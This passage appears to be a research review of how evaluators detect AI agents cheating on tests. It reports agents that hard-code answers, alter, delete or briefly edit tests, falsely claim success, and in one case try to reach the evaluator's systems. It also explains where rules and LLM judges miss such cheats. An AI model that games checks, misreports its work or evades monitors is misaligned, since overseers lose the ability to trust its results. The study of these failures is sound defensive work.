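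Fixed rules can also flag many runs that are not cheating. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, uses rules that search commands, code changes and claims of success. The rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and an LLM judge classed 31 of those as cheating, a precision of 5.7%. The rules were deliberately broad because the judge would sort the results, and ordinary debugging often triggered them. The judge did not review the other 1,953 runs, so these figures give no estimate of how much cheating the rules missed.

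### EvilGenie: three screens on 154 problems

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents could read and edit the visible tests. The researchers held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests contained errors or accepted only one of several correct answers. A program written without cheating could hardly pass some of these. The other 145 problems produced 435 runs. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

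| Final classification | Runs | Flagged by held-out tests | Flagged by file check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating (hard-coded answers or altered tests) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Heuristic solution | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| Deleted test file | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Legitimate attempt | 394 | 4 | 0 |

The held-out tests flagged nine runs and the file check flagged six, with none in common. Raw agreement is still about 97%, but kappa is −0.02.

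A heuristic solution uses a method that works on many test inputs but not in general. For example, one program searched for the answer on small inputs and returned 0 on large ones. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every held-out test because the benchmark's test cases did not cover the problem well. More held-out tests from the same source might not have exposed them.

The held-out tests missed hard-coding for another reason. Claude wrote test answers into its program on three unambiguous problems, and according to the paper's table, two of these programs failed the visible tests. The held-out screen covers only programs that pass the visible tests, so it excludes such cases. That is harmless if the evaluator wants to protect the score, since these programs failed anyway, but a study of how often agents try to cheat would undercount attempts. Four of the nine held-out flags were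 for honest programs that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case.

The file check flagged six runs, all by Gemini, and the program was correct in each, so the check found unwanted behaviour but no undeserved passes. In five runs, Gemini deleted the test file after passing the tests, apparently as a habit of tidying up. In the sixth, it edited the testing script to remove a time limit. Gabor and colleagues count this as cheating, although the program also passed the original tests. (Another passage gives six deletions, possibly including this edit.)

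File checks can be much more useful with other agents. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B write programs for competition problems. Where it could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcut attempts in one part of the data involved changing them. The figure is this high partly because of how runs were labelled. A rule labelled a run honest, without individual review, if the program failed the visible tests and the agent had not changed them, so failed attempts to hard-code answers would rarely count as shortcuts.

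### How reliable are the judges' scores?

The LLM judges in *EvilGenie* read the problem and the final program but not the tests. On the unambiguous problems, the Codex and Claude runs contained only four known cheats. GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet 3.5 caught all four without a false alarm, GPT-5 caught all four with one false alarm, and GPT-3.5 missed all four.

On the ambiguous problems, each judge missed two or three of the seven known cheats. (The paper's text gives 12 cheats in all, but its tables add up to 11.) Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose tests expected a wrong answer. The agents had added special logic to produce that answer, and a judge that had not seen the tests could take this for an honest mistake.

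People reviewed only 27 cases, nearly all because a screen had flagged them. The researchers spot-checked some of the other runs and assumed the rest were honest. A cheat that every screen missed would therefore count as an honest run rather than as a miss. If the screens together found six of ten cheats, a judge that caught those six would have a measured sensitivity of 100% but a true sensitivity of 60%. The false-alarm counts are more trustworthy because people checked the flags.

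Even with a single judge, the measured rate of cheating depends on how cheating is defined. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as outright cheating, but the figure rises to 25.3% if heuristic solutions count too. The definition also affected detector performance in *HACKTRACE*. Where agents could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating separated attempts from honest runs poorly, with AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650, while detectors trained on all attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998.

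### Truthgate: 55 cheats on impossible tasks

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) avoids the problem of unreviewed runs by using tasks that no correct program can pass. A typical task is an ordinary programming problem in which one test expects the wrong value. Any program that passes must return that wrong value, so every pass is a case of cheating.

The comparison covers 55 cheats by three Claude 5.5 models and 202 honest passes on the unaltered tasks. Held-out tests would catch all 55 by definition, so Ghosh does not treat them as a competing screen. The judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5.

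| Screen | Cheats caught | Honest passes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, full record | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| LLM judge, agent's final report only | 55 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| LLM judge, report and list of changed files | 55 of 55 | 4 of 202 |
| Fixed rules over files, actions and network use | 27 of 55 | 5 of 202 |
| Keyword check, full record | 13 of 55 | 10 of 202 |
| Keyword check, agent's final report only | 0 of 55 | 0 of 202 |

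Every cheat was a special case written into the program. None left an edited test file, so rules that look for such edits, which would have caught most of Qwen3-8B's shortcuts, found nothing. The most relevant rule searched the program for values copied from the tests. Ghosh had predicted that it would catch at least 80% of new cheats, but it caught 20 of 44 (45%). It missed formulas fitted to the test data and special cases that used no distinctive value, such as returning 0 when the input is 0.

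The judge caught every cheat that the fixed rules caught. On honest runs, the rules and the judge can share at most two flags, because all five of the rules' flags were for network attempts and three of the judge's were for agents that had adapted their code to fit a faulty test. These counts put kappa between 0.51 and 0.56, and the highest possible value at these flag rates is 0.64. As with screens R and S, most of the disagreement is over strictness. But changing the cut-off would not close the gap, because a rule that looks for copied values has nothing to match in the cheats it missed.

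The judge's perfect result may be partly due to the agents' admissions. After each run, Ghosh asked the agent for a final report on what it had changed and why, and all 55 reports mentioned the special case. The judge could succeed by reading the admission, possibly even when given the full record, since that includes the report. Without the request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned the special case in none of their 52 cheats. The keyword check caught nothing in the 55 reports, so even a plain admission is of little use to a screen that doesn't recognise the wording.

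The study also shows why a log of actions can reveal more than the final files. In three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test so it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next command. Comparing the files before and after the run would show no change to the test.

These results come from short, single-function programs, one kind of cheat, and a judge from the same model family as the agents. Longer tasks seem harder to judge. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as judges on 5,021 responses from six datasets. On the two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps, the four strongest judges with full results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other four datasets. Their sensitivity, the share of cheating they caught, was 24.7 to 28.4 points lower. Those two datasets also differ in their tasks, labels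 and mix of cheating, so length alone may not explain the difference.

Judges may also accept the agent's explanations too readily. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that its three best judges agreed closely (kappa 0.81). A manual analysis of the judges' reasoning found that they sometimes treated the agent's own account as evidence that a run was benign, and tended to dismiss degenerate programs as poor engineering.

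### A small classifier against an LLM judge

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which an agent claims to have done something it hasn't. For example, a customer-service agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund, but the database contains no refund. The benchmark's grader checks the database and scores such a run as a failure, so the false claim doesn't inflate the score. The question is whether a screen can find these runs from the transcript alone.

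Advani trained a small classifier on the words and word pairs in labelled runs. When it flagged the most suspicious 5% of runs, it found 51% of the false successes. The strongest LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 6% at the same flag rate.

These percentages greatly exaggerate the gap, because the two screens faced different base rates. The base rate follows from the other figures:

base rate = flag rate × precision / sensitivity.

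When flagging 5% of runs, the classifier had 72% precision and caught 51% of false successes, which implies that about 7% of the runs in its test set were false successes (0.05 × 0.72 / 0.51). The judge had 56% precision and caught 6%, which implies about 47% (0.05 × 0.56 / 0.06). These shares fit the data, since the full collection contained 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, while the judge's test set contained about 95 and 105. At that flag rate, even a perfect judge could have found only about 11% of the false successes in its test set, while a perfect classifier could have found about 71% in its own.

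The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it allows a fairer comparison. The classifier still did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 against 0.64 for the best judge, but it had learned from labelled runs in the same kind of customer service, and the judge had no such training examples. When Advani trained the classifier on airline cases and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67.

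Three of the judges appeared to treat confident language as evidence of success. Among failed runs, they rated those that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed", on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that ended with an admission of failure. Giving Sonnet the full task specification did not help (AUROC 0.632). Hiding the agent's closing message raised its AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640.

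On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the classifier's AUROC was 0.95 and the best judge's was 0.54. This comparison is weak evidence about the judges. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, but every run in their test set had failed, and half of the agents had admitted it. A judge that correctly answered no every time, with equal confidence, would have an AUROC of 0.5.

If judges rely on the agent's account, that could explain much of the difference from *Truthgate*, where the agents admitted what they had done. The agents here wrongly claimed to have succeeded.

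### Why the ranking changes

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) offers a more controlled explanation. A scripted agent handles refund requests correctly, and software then inserts a single fault into a copy of the run. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. Eight fixed rules check the agent's actions. Two LLM judges use the same 14-billion-parameter model. One sees only the customer's request and the final reply, while the other sees every step and is instructed to check each one.

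| Fault | Rules | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 0% | 50% | 18% |
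| Clean runs wrongly flagged | 0% | 33% | 0% |

Across all six faults, the rules catch 67% and the step-checking judge catches 86%. If the only faults were wrong refunds and early stops, the rules would catch all of them and the judge 98%. Which screen catches more can therefore depend on the mix of faults.

The faults in the first four rows leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge receives the same text for a faulty run as for its clean original. It flagged a third to three quarters of the faulty runs, but it flagged the clean originals at identical rates. It therefore detected none of the faults and was flagging many refund replies whether or not the agent had made a mistake. Mohammadi accounts for this by subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies. The difference is 0 for the reply-only judge on all four faults and 100 points for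 the step-checking judge.

A screen can miss evidence in its input if it isn't set up to check for it. The rules never read the reply, so they cannot catch an invented promise. The step-checking judge sees the reply, but it caught one of the four invented promises every time and the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. In most of its misses, it discussed the reply without objecting. Telling the same model to judge only the reply, while still showing it every step, cut the gap between its flag rates on the first four faults and on clean runs from 100 to 69 points.

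Adding a rule to close one gap can create another problem. A rule that requires the agent's calls to follow a fixed sequence catches all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice. But it also flags 27 of 47 runs by a real language model that the original rules had passed, often because the model escalated a case more than once.

Those 47 runs come from a smaller test in which a model handled 60 requests itself. The original checks marked the other 13 as faulty, all because the agent had stopped early. In reruns, the reply-only judge caught 11 of the 13 and the step-checking judge caught 6, although the step-checking judge had caught more of the inserted faults. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 remaining runs, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. The seven early stops that the step-checking judge missed all ended with a reply that read as if the request had been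 resolved, much like Advani's false successes.

### Transcript review at CAISI and AISI

Government evaluators use LLM judges mainly to decide which transcripts people should read. CAISI gives each transcript to three reviewer models, along with the original score and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence in any cheating from 1 to 10 and lists the relevant messages. CAISI averages the ratings and reports detections with an average of at least 5. Averaging removes some false alarms, but it can also exclude cheating that only one reviewer detected. For example, if one reviewer gives a 10 and the other two give a 1, the average is 4 and the transcript isn't flagged.

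People then checked every successful cheat that CAISI reported. As in *EvilGenie*, this guards against false alarms in the published cases but doesn't reveal any cheating the reviewers missed.

CAISI also used disagreement among its LLM reviewers to write better instructions. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes starting with overly suspicious reviewers, reading the transcripts they flagged, and rewriting unclear rules where they disagreed. The reviewers had often mistaken legitimate solutions to security puzzles for shortcuts, and became much more reliable once they received the intended solution. Clearer rules in the agents' own instructions reduced false alarms further.

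Fixed patterns are still suitable for detecting simple events. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses a pattern search to find unrecognised commands and an LLM screen to find refusals that develop over a whole transcript.

AISI also combines an LLM monitor with human review. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had tested for cheating on its cybersecurity tasks had tried to cheat. The models answered unreliably when asked about their conduct, whereas *Truthgate* reports 55 admissions. This could be because Ghosh asked for a report on the work while AISI asked about suspicious or prohibited actions, or because the models and tasks were different. AISI also suggests that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

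The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, but AISI found cases in which a model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

In one run, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert, but no information leaked. The alert was evidence from outside the transcript and did not depend on the model's account of its actions.

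## Does agreement among several screens make them right?

CAISI averages the ratings of three LLM reviewers, and it seems reasonable to trust a flag more if a second screen also raises it. How much more depends on whether the screens make the same mistakes. Vote entropy, a measure of disagreement on a panel of judges, is zero when all the judges are right and also when all of them are wrong (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026). LLM judges often have shared errors, meaning that they make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

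### Judges that agree closely

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build models that predict a value from a table of numbers. Each of the three tasks contains a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In the first, the same users appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a user's past values instead of predicting new ones. In the second, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the third, the labels are random, with two equally likely values, so an agent can score well above 50% only by fitting the public labels.

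Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, classified 1,258 runs as honest or as using a shortcut. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.872.

| Task | Flagged by Claude | Flagged by GPT | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated users | 81% | 84% | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Near-copies | 72% | 73% | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Coin-flip labels | 12% | 21% | 86.4% | 0.52 |

On the coin-flip task, GPT flagged 88 runs and Claude flagged 49, including 41 that both flagged. Because their flag rates differed so much, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.67, so a large part of the disagreement is about how strictly to flag runs. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges' different thresholds for what counts as noise.

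Agreement was higher on the other two tasks partly because the judges saw each run's score on the hidden test. The median gap between public and hidden prediction error was 1.005 for flagged runs and 0.012 for the rest, so any judge that uses this gap can sort most of the runs the same way. A third judge, GLM-5.2, also agreed closely with the first two (kappas of 0.93 and 0.87).

The study also compared the judges with 31 human labels, of which 25 remained after it removed unclear cases. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25. The judges agreed with each other on 23, and matched the human label on 18 of those. So each judge made six errors, and they shared five of them. If the errors had been independent, the judges would have shared one or two.

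Those 18 of 23 cases do not imply that 78% of all agreed verdicts are correct, because Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. They describe the comparison as a disagreement audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Even for cases this difficult, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 90%. The audit does show that the two judges can be wrong together, but their kappa does not measure how often this happens.

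The gap between agreement and accuracy is larger in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, which tested judges on 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them honest. The three best judges came from different companies and agreed on 90.9% of cases (kappa 0.812). Repeated runs of a single model agreed on 90.1% (kappa 0.795), so switching to another company's judge changed about as many verdicts as rerunning the same judge.

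Yet the best judge's detection score was only 63% when it could compare ten transcripts at once, and 45% when it judged one at a time. The score is an F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged over honest and dishonest transcripts. Suppose two judges each classify 65% of transcripts correctly and agree on 91%. Both would then be wrong on about 30% of the transcripts, compared with 12% if their errors were independent.

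Repeated runs also agreed perfectly on tool abuse, although it was among the kinds of cheating that judges identified least well. One likely source of consistent mistakes is that when the user in a transcript accepted a dishonest solution, judges often took this as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Broader evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

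Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. This matters for judges because evaluators usually choose the most accurate models available. When Kim and colleagues graded other models using one model's answers as the key, they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key were marked correct.

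Some of this agreement may have other causes. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options attract people as well as models. Some answer keys are also wrong, so models that all answer such a question correctly would be counted as sharing an error.

Two studies from 2026 measured shared errors in LLM judges directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. They then converted the average correlation r between the errors of n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

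effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For ten judges built from five small open-weight models, r was 0.206, which gives an effective number of 3.5. This number measures how precisely the panel can estimate an average, not how often a majority vote will be right.

Stronger judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were right on about 92% of 400 comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

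If two judges each err 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.64% of comparisons, and a verdict they agree on is wrong 0.75% of the time. If both are wrong 7.7 times as often as that, or on 4.9% of comparisons, an agreed verdict is wrong about 5% of the time, which is still lower than the 8% error rate of a single judge.

Mixing strong and weak judges made the panel more independent, because the two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three judges from different companies had reached 93.3% on their own, so a judge with different errors can still make too many to be worth adding.

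*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. On 1,000 items, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 29 of those unanimous verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. Choosing judges from different companies would not have solved the problem, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different families.

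The difficulty of some items for everyone, measured by how much people disagreed on them, explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli's items came from a dataset chosen to study human disagreement, and the "correct" label was the majority choice of 100 people, so some of the panel's errors may be defensible readings. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7.

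Only the panels in the two shortcut studies were screening for invalid answers, so the other panels' correlations may not carry over exactly. But they are enough to rule out independence as a default assumption.

### Requiring both flags or accepting either

Shared errors change the results of combining screens. Suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are invalid. The first screen has a sensitivity of 80% and the second 70%, and both have a specificity of 95%. On its own, the first flags 400 invalid answers and 475 valid ones, for a precision of 46%.

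An evaluator can treat an answer as suspect when either screen flags it, or only when both do. If the screens' errors are independent, both flag 56% of the invalid answers (0.8 × 0.7) and 0.25% of the valid ones (0.05 × 0.05). That gives 280 correct flags and about 24 false ones, for a precision of 92%. Accepting a flag from either screen catches 94% of the invalid answers but also flags 926 valid ones, which lowers precision to 34%.

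If 60% of each screen's false flags fell on the same valid answers, for instance because both screens mistake unusual formatting for a shortcut, the screens would share 285 false flags instead of 24. The last column of the table also assumes that the second screen misses 80 of the 100 invalid answers that the first one misses, instead of 30.

| | Independent errors | Shared false flags | Shared false flags and misses |
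|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the screens | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Both required: invalid answers found | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| Both required: precision | 92% | 50% | 54% |
| Either accepted: invalid answers found | 94% | 94% | 84% |
| Either accepted: precision | 34% | 41% | 39% |

Each screen's accuracy is the same in every column. When the screens' errors overlap, the kappa between them more than doubles, but the precision of a double flag falls from 92% to about 50%. In both columns with shared errors, requiring two flags improves little on the first screen's 46% precision, so a high kappa is a poor reason to trust a double flag.

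The better rule also depends on what happens to flagged answers. If software discards them, requiring both screens to flag an answer protects valid answers. If people will review them, accepting a flag from either screen may be worth the extra reading. If the screens' errors are independent, reviewers would read 521 more answers than with the first screen alone and find 70 more invalid ones. If the screens share false flags and misses, reviewers would read 210 more answers and find only 20 more invalid ones.

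### Rules and judges on clinical errors

Combining screens works best when they miss different things. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with 193 correct runs in which an agent worked with simulated medical records. Software then made 416 faulty copies of these runs, each with one error. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, and a majority of six LLM judges caught 87%. At least one of these two methods caught 97%.

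| Error | Faulty runs | Caught by rules | Caught by judge majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts a lab result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped lab check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Claims an order it never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
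| Wrong medical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |

For seven of the eight error types, the rules or the judges caught every case. Nearly all the improvement comes from this difference in which errors they catch. The judges always caught wrong codes, which the rules didn't check for, but sometimes overlooked actions missing from a run.

The combination therefore missed only misreported values, such as a lab result that contradicts the patient's record. The overall rate of 97% implies that it missed between 11 and 14 of them. If the rules and the judges had made independent mistakes here, about 12 misreported values (30% × 65% × 60) would have gotten past both, so there is little sign that their errors were correlated.

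The six judges had much more in common with each other. Mohammadi's measure is the flag rate on faulty runs minus the rate on the correct originals. The best single judge scored 0.81 on it, and all six together scored about 0.85. Ghafouri attributes the small gain to their overlapping errors. In some of their misses, the judges noticed the problem but still called the run safe. In a review of 40 verdicts that wrongly called a run safe, nine explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

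The 97% figure doesn't account for false alarms. Ghafouri kept a run as a correct original only if it passed the rule-based checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The checker's rules also closely match several of the inserted error types, so it may do worse on errors that nobody anticipated. Even the best judge raised enough false alarms that only 25% of its flags would be correct if 1% of real runs contained an error, and 63% if 5% did.

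### Questions that the screens missed

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested combining screens for faulty test questions, using 997 maths questions from GSM8K. Human reviewers had earlier marked 88 of these as ambiguous or as having a wrong answer key.

The screens use the results of 90 language models on these questions. They rely on the assumption behind most leaderboards that a model's average score captures all the relevant information about its ability. If so, the questions measure a single ability, and a stronger model is more likely to answer each one correctly. Across models, success on any question should then correlate positively with success on the others. A question that weak models tend to get right and strong models tend to get wrong breaks this pattern.

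One such question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The answer is $7, but the software marked "$7.00" as wrong, so it penalised models that used the question's price format.

The three screens measure this pattern in different ways. One averages a question's correlations with the other questions, another compares those associations with what chance would produce, and the third correlates the question with the total score. All three did better than two simpler methods, but reviewers still had to work far down each screen's list to find all 88 invalid questions. When reviewers checked only questions flagged by all three screens, a higher share of the first ones they checked were invalid, but they found fewer invalid questions in total than when any one flag was enough. A majority vote gave results between the two.

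Truong and colleagues connect this to the "no free lunch" principle in anomaly detection. No detector is best for every mix of normal and abnormal data, because each relies on some assumption about what an abnormal case looks like. These screens rely on the assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability. If it tests several unrelated or competing skills, a good question can correlate negatively with others. A faulty question can also fit the expected pattern, for instance if stronger models are better at guessing what an ambiguous question means.

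Combining the three screens cannot reveal a fault that all three miss. If the answer key is wrong and all 90 models give the same correct answer, every model scores 0 on that question. The scores then have no variation to correlate, so none of the screens can detect the error. This is more likely when the models are similar. In the study, detection improved as the researchers included more models from more organisations, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

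The 88 labels are also incomplete. They leave out grading faults, and an expert who followed the screens' flags found 16 more invalid questions, so some flags counted as false alarms may have been correct. Experts also reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of the nine benchmarks, and on the benchmark with the highest share of real faults, 84% had them. That supports using the screens to decide which questions people should read first, but it doesn't show how many of the other questions are faulty.

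### Estimating accuracy without true labels

Medical researchers often compare several imperfect tests for a disease. They use latent class models, which treat each patient's true status as unknown and infer it from the pattern of test results. Dawid and Skene published an early version in 1979 to estimate the error rates of people who classify the same cases, and evaluators now apply it to LLM judges.

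The method assumes that the screens' errors are independent once the true status is fixed. With base rate b, sensitivities s1 and s2, and specificities c1 and c2, the share of answers that both screens flag is then

b × s1 × s2 + (1 − b) × (1 − c1) × (1 − c2).

The first term covers invalid answers and the second covers valid ones. Similar formulas give the shares for the other combinations of verdicts. The software searches for the values that best reproduce the observed shares. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess about which answers are invalid, often the majority vote, and calculates each screen's error rates from that guess. It then uses those rates to update the probability that each answer is invalid, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

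Two screens on one dataset provide too little information to estimate their accuracy, because their four counts give only three independent numbers once the total is fixed, and there are five unknowns. Three screens give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough when used on two populations with different base rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. This method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations, which is doubtful for screens because their sensitivity can change with the kind of fault, as it did in Ghafouri's study.

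Shared errors are a more serious problem. The two screens in the earlier example share 60% of their false flags, and their misses are independent. If we add a third screen with a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 95% and errors independent of the other two, a latent class model that assumes independence gives the following estimates.

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 10.1% |
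| First screen: sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| First screen: specificity | 95% | 99.2% |
| Second screen: sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Second screen: specificity | 95% | 98.7% |
| Third screen: sensitivity | 70% | 37% |
| Third screen: specificity | 95% | 95% |

The model counts about 507 valid answers as invalid because the first two screens flag so many of the same ones. This doubles the estimated base rate and makes both screens look far more specific than they are. The first screen's estimated precision is 92%, but its true precision is 46%. The third screen doesn't share the mistake, so it appears to miss most of the invalid answers. An evaluator who trusted the estimates would drop the only screen with independent errors.

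No one could detect this from the data, because the wrong estimates reproduce all eight combinations of verdicts exactly and would pass a test of model fit.

The same weakness appears with real data. Kohli found that the Dawid–Skene method was right on 70.7% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, while a simple majority vote was right on 72.0%. On another dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than the majority vote. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied repeated ratings from a single model. On one balanced benchmark, ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones, and a standard latent class model underestimated the error rates.

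Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to a latent class model. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five medical tests on 500 patients, where four of the tests worked in a similar way. When the tests' errors were related, assuming independence biased the estimates. Allowing for related errors removed much of the risk of bias with little loss of precision, so Keddie and colleagues recommend it even when researchers are unsure whether the errors are related.

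But it helped that their models specified which four tests might share errors and treated the fifth as independent. An evaluator with three LLM judges may have no screen that can safely be treated as independent. Each extra term also adds an unknown, and the data may then not be enough to produce a unique estimate, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*.

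*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves the stronger result that if the models' errors can be related in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with every base rate from 0% to 100%. Assuming only that invalid answers get at least as many flags as valid ones does not narrow this range, because it still allows the flags to be uninformative.

Outside evidence about accuracy does narrow it. If a screen flags a share w of all answers, and people have established that its sensitivity is at least s and its specificity at least c, then

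(w + c − 1) / c ≤ base rate ≤ w / s.

The first screen in the example flags 8.75% of the answers. If human checks showed a sensitivity of at least 70% and a specificity of at least 93%, the base rate would have to be between 1.9% and 12.5%. That range is wide, but it holds regardless of how the screens' errors are related.

### Checking a random sample by hand

Human review of a random sample provides this outside evidence without assuming anything about shared errors. The sample has to include answers that no screen flagged, because checking only flagged answers measures precision but not sensitivity. Sensitivity was also hard to determine in *EvilGenie*, where people reviewed few unflagged runs.

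A simple random sample is inefficient when invalid answers are rare. Among 500 answers drawn at random from the example, about 25 would be invalid. If the first screen had flagged 20 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 61% to 91%.

Sampling separately from each combination of verdicts makes better use of the reviewers' time. If the screens wrongly flag the same answers but their misses are independent, the example gives these groups.

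| Verdicts | Answers | Truly invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Both screens flag | 565 | 280 |
| Only the first flags | 310 | 120 |
| Only the second flags | 260 | 70 |
| Neither flags | 8,865 | 30 |

Reviewing 100 answers from the first group would be enough to show that about half of the double flags are false, give or take ten percentage points. The evaluator could then estimate the totals by weighting the result for each group by the group's size. BaitBench's audit did not allow such an estimate because it concentrated on hard cases and did not randomly sample the rest.

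The last group, the unflagged answers, takes the most work to review. A random 300 of its 8,865 answers would contain about one invalid answer on average, and often none. If reviewers found none, up to about 1% of the group, or 89 answers, could still be invalid. The two screens together would then have found as little as 84% of all invalid answers. A third judge that misses the same invalid answers wouldn't narrow this range, but reviewing more unflagged answers would.

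*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reaches a similar conclusion about estimating an overall rate. Methods that correct the model's ratings using a random sample of human labels need weaker assumptions than a latent class model. When the ratings separate the two classes poorly, additional human labels help more than additional ratings.

Human labels contain errors too. Three software engineers independently judged whether each of the 517 coding transcripts contained a shortcut, with a kappa of 0.78. If two people label the same cases without seeing the screens' results, an evaluator can count how many of a screen's apparent errors fall on cases that people also find unclear.
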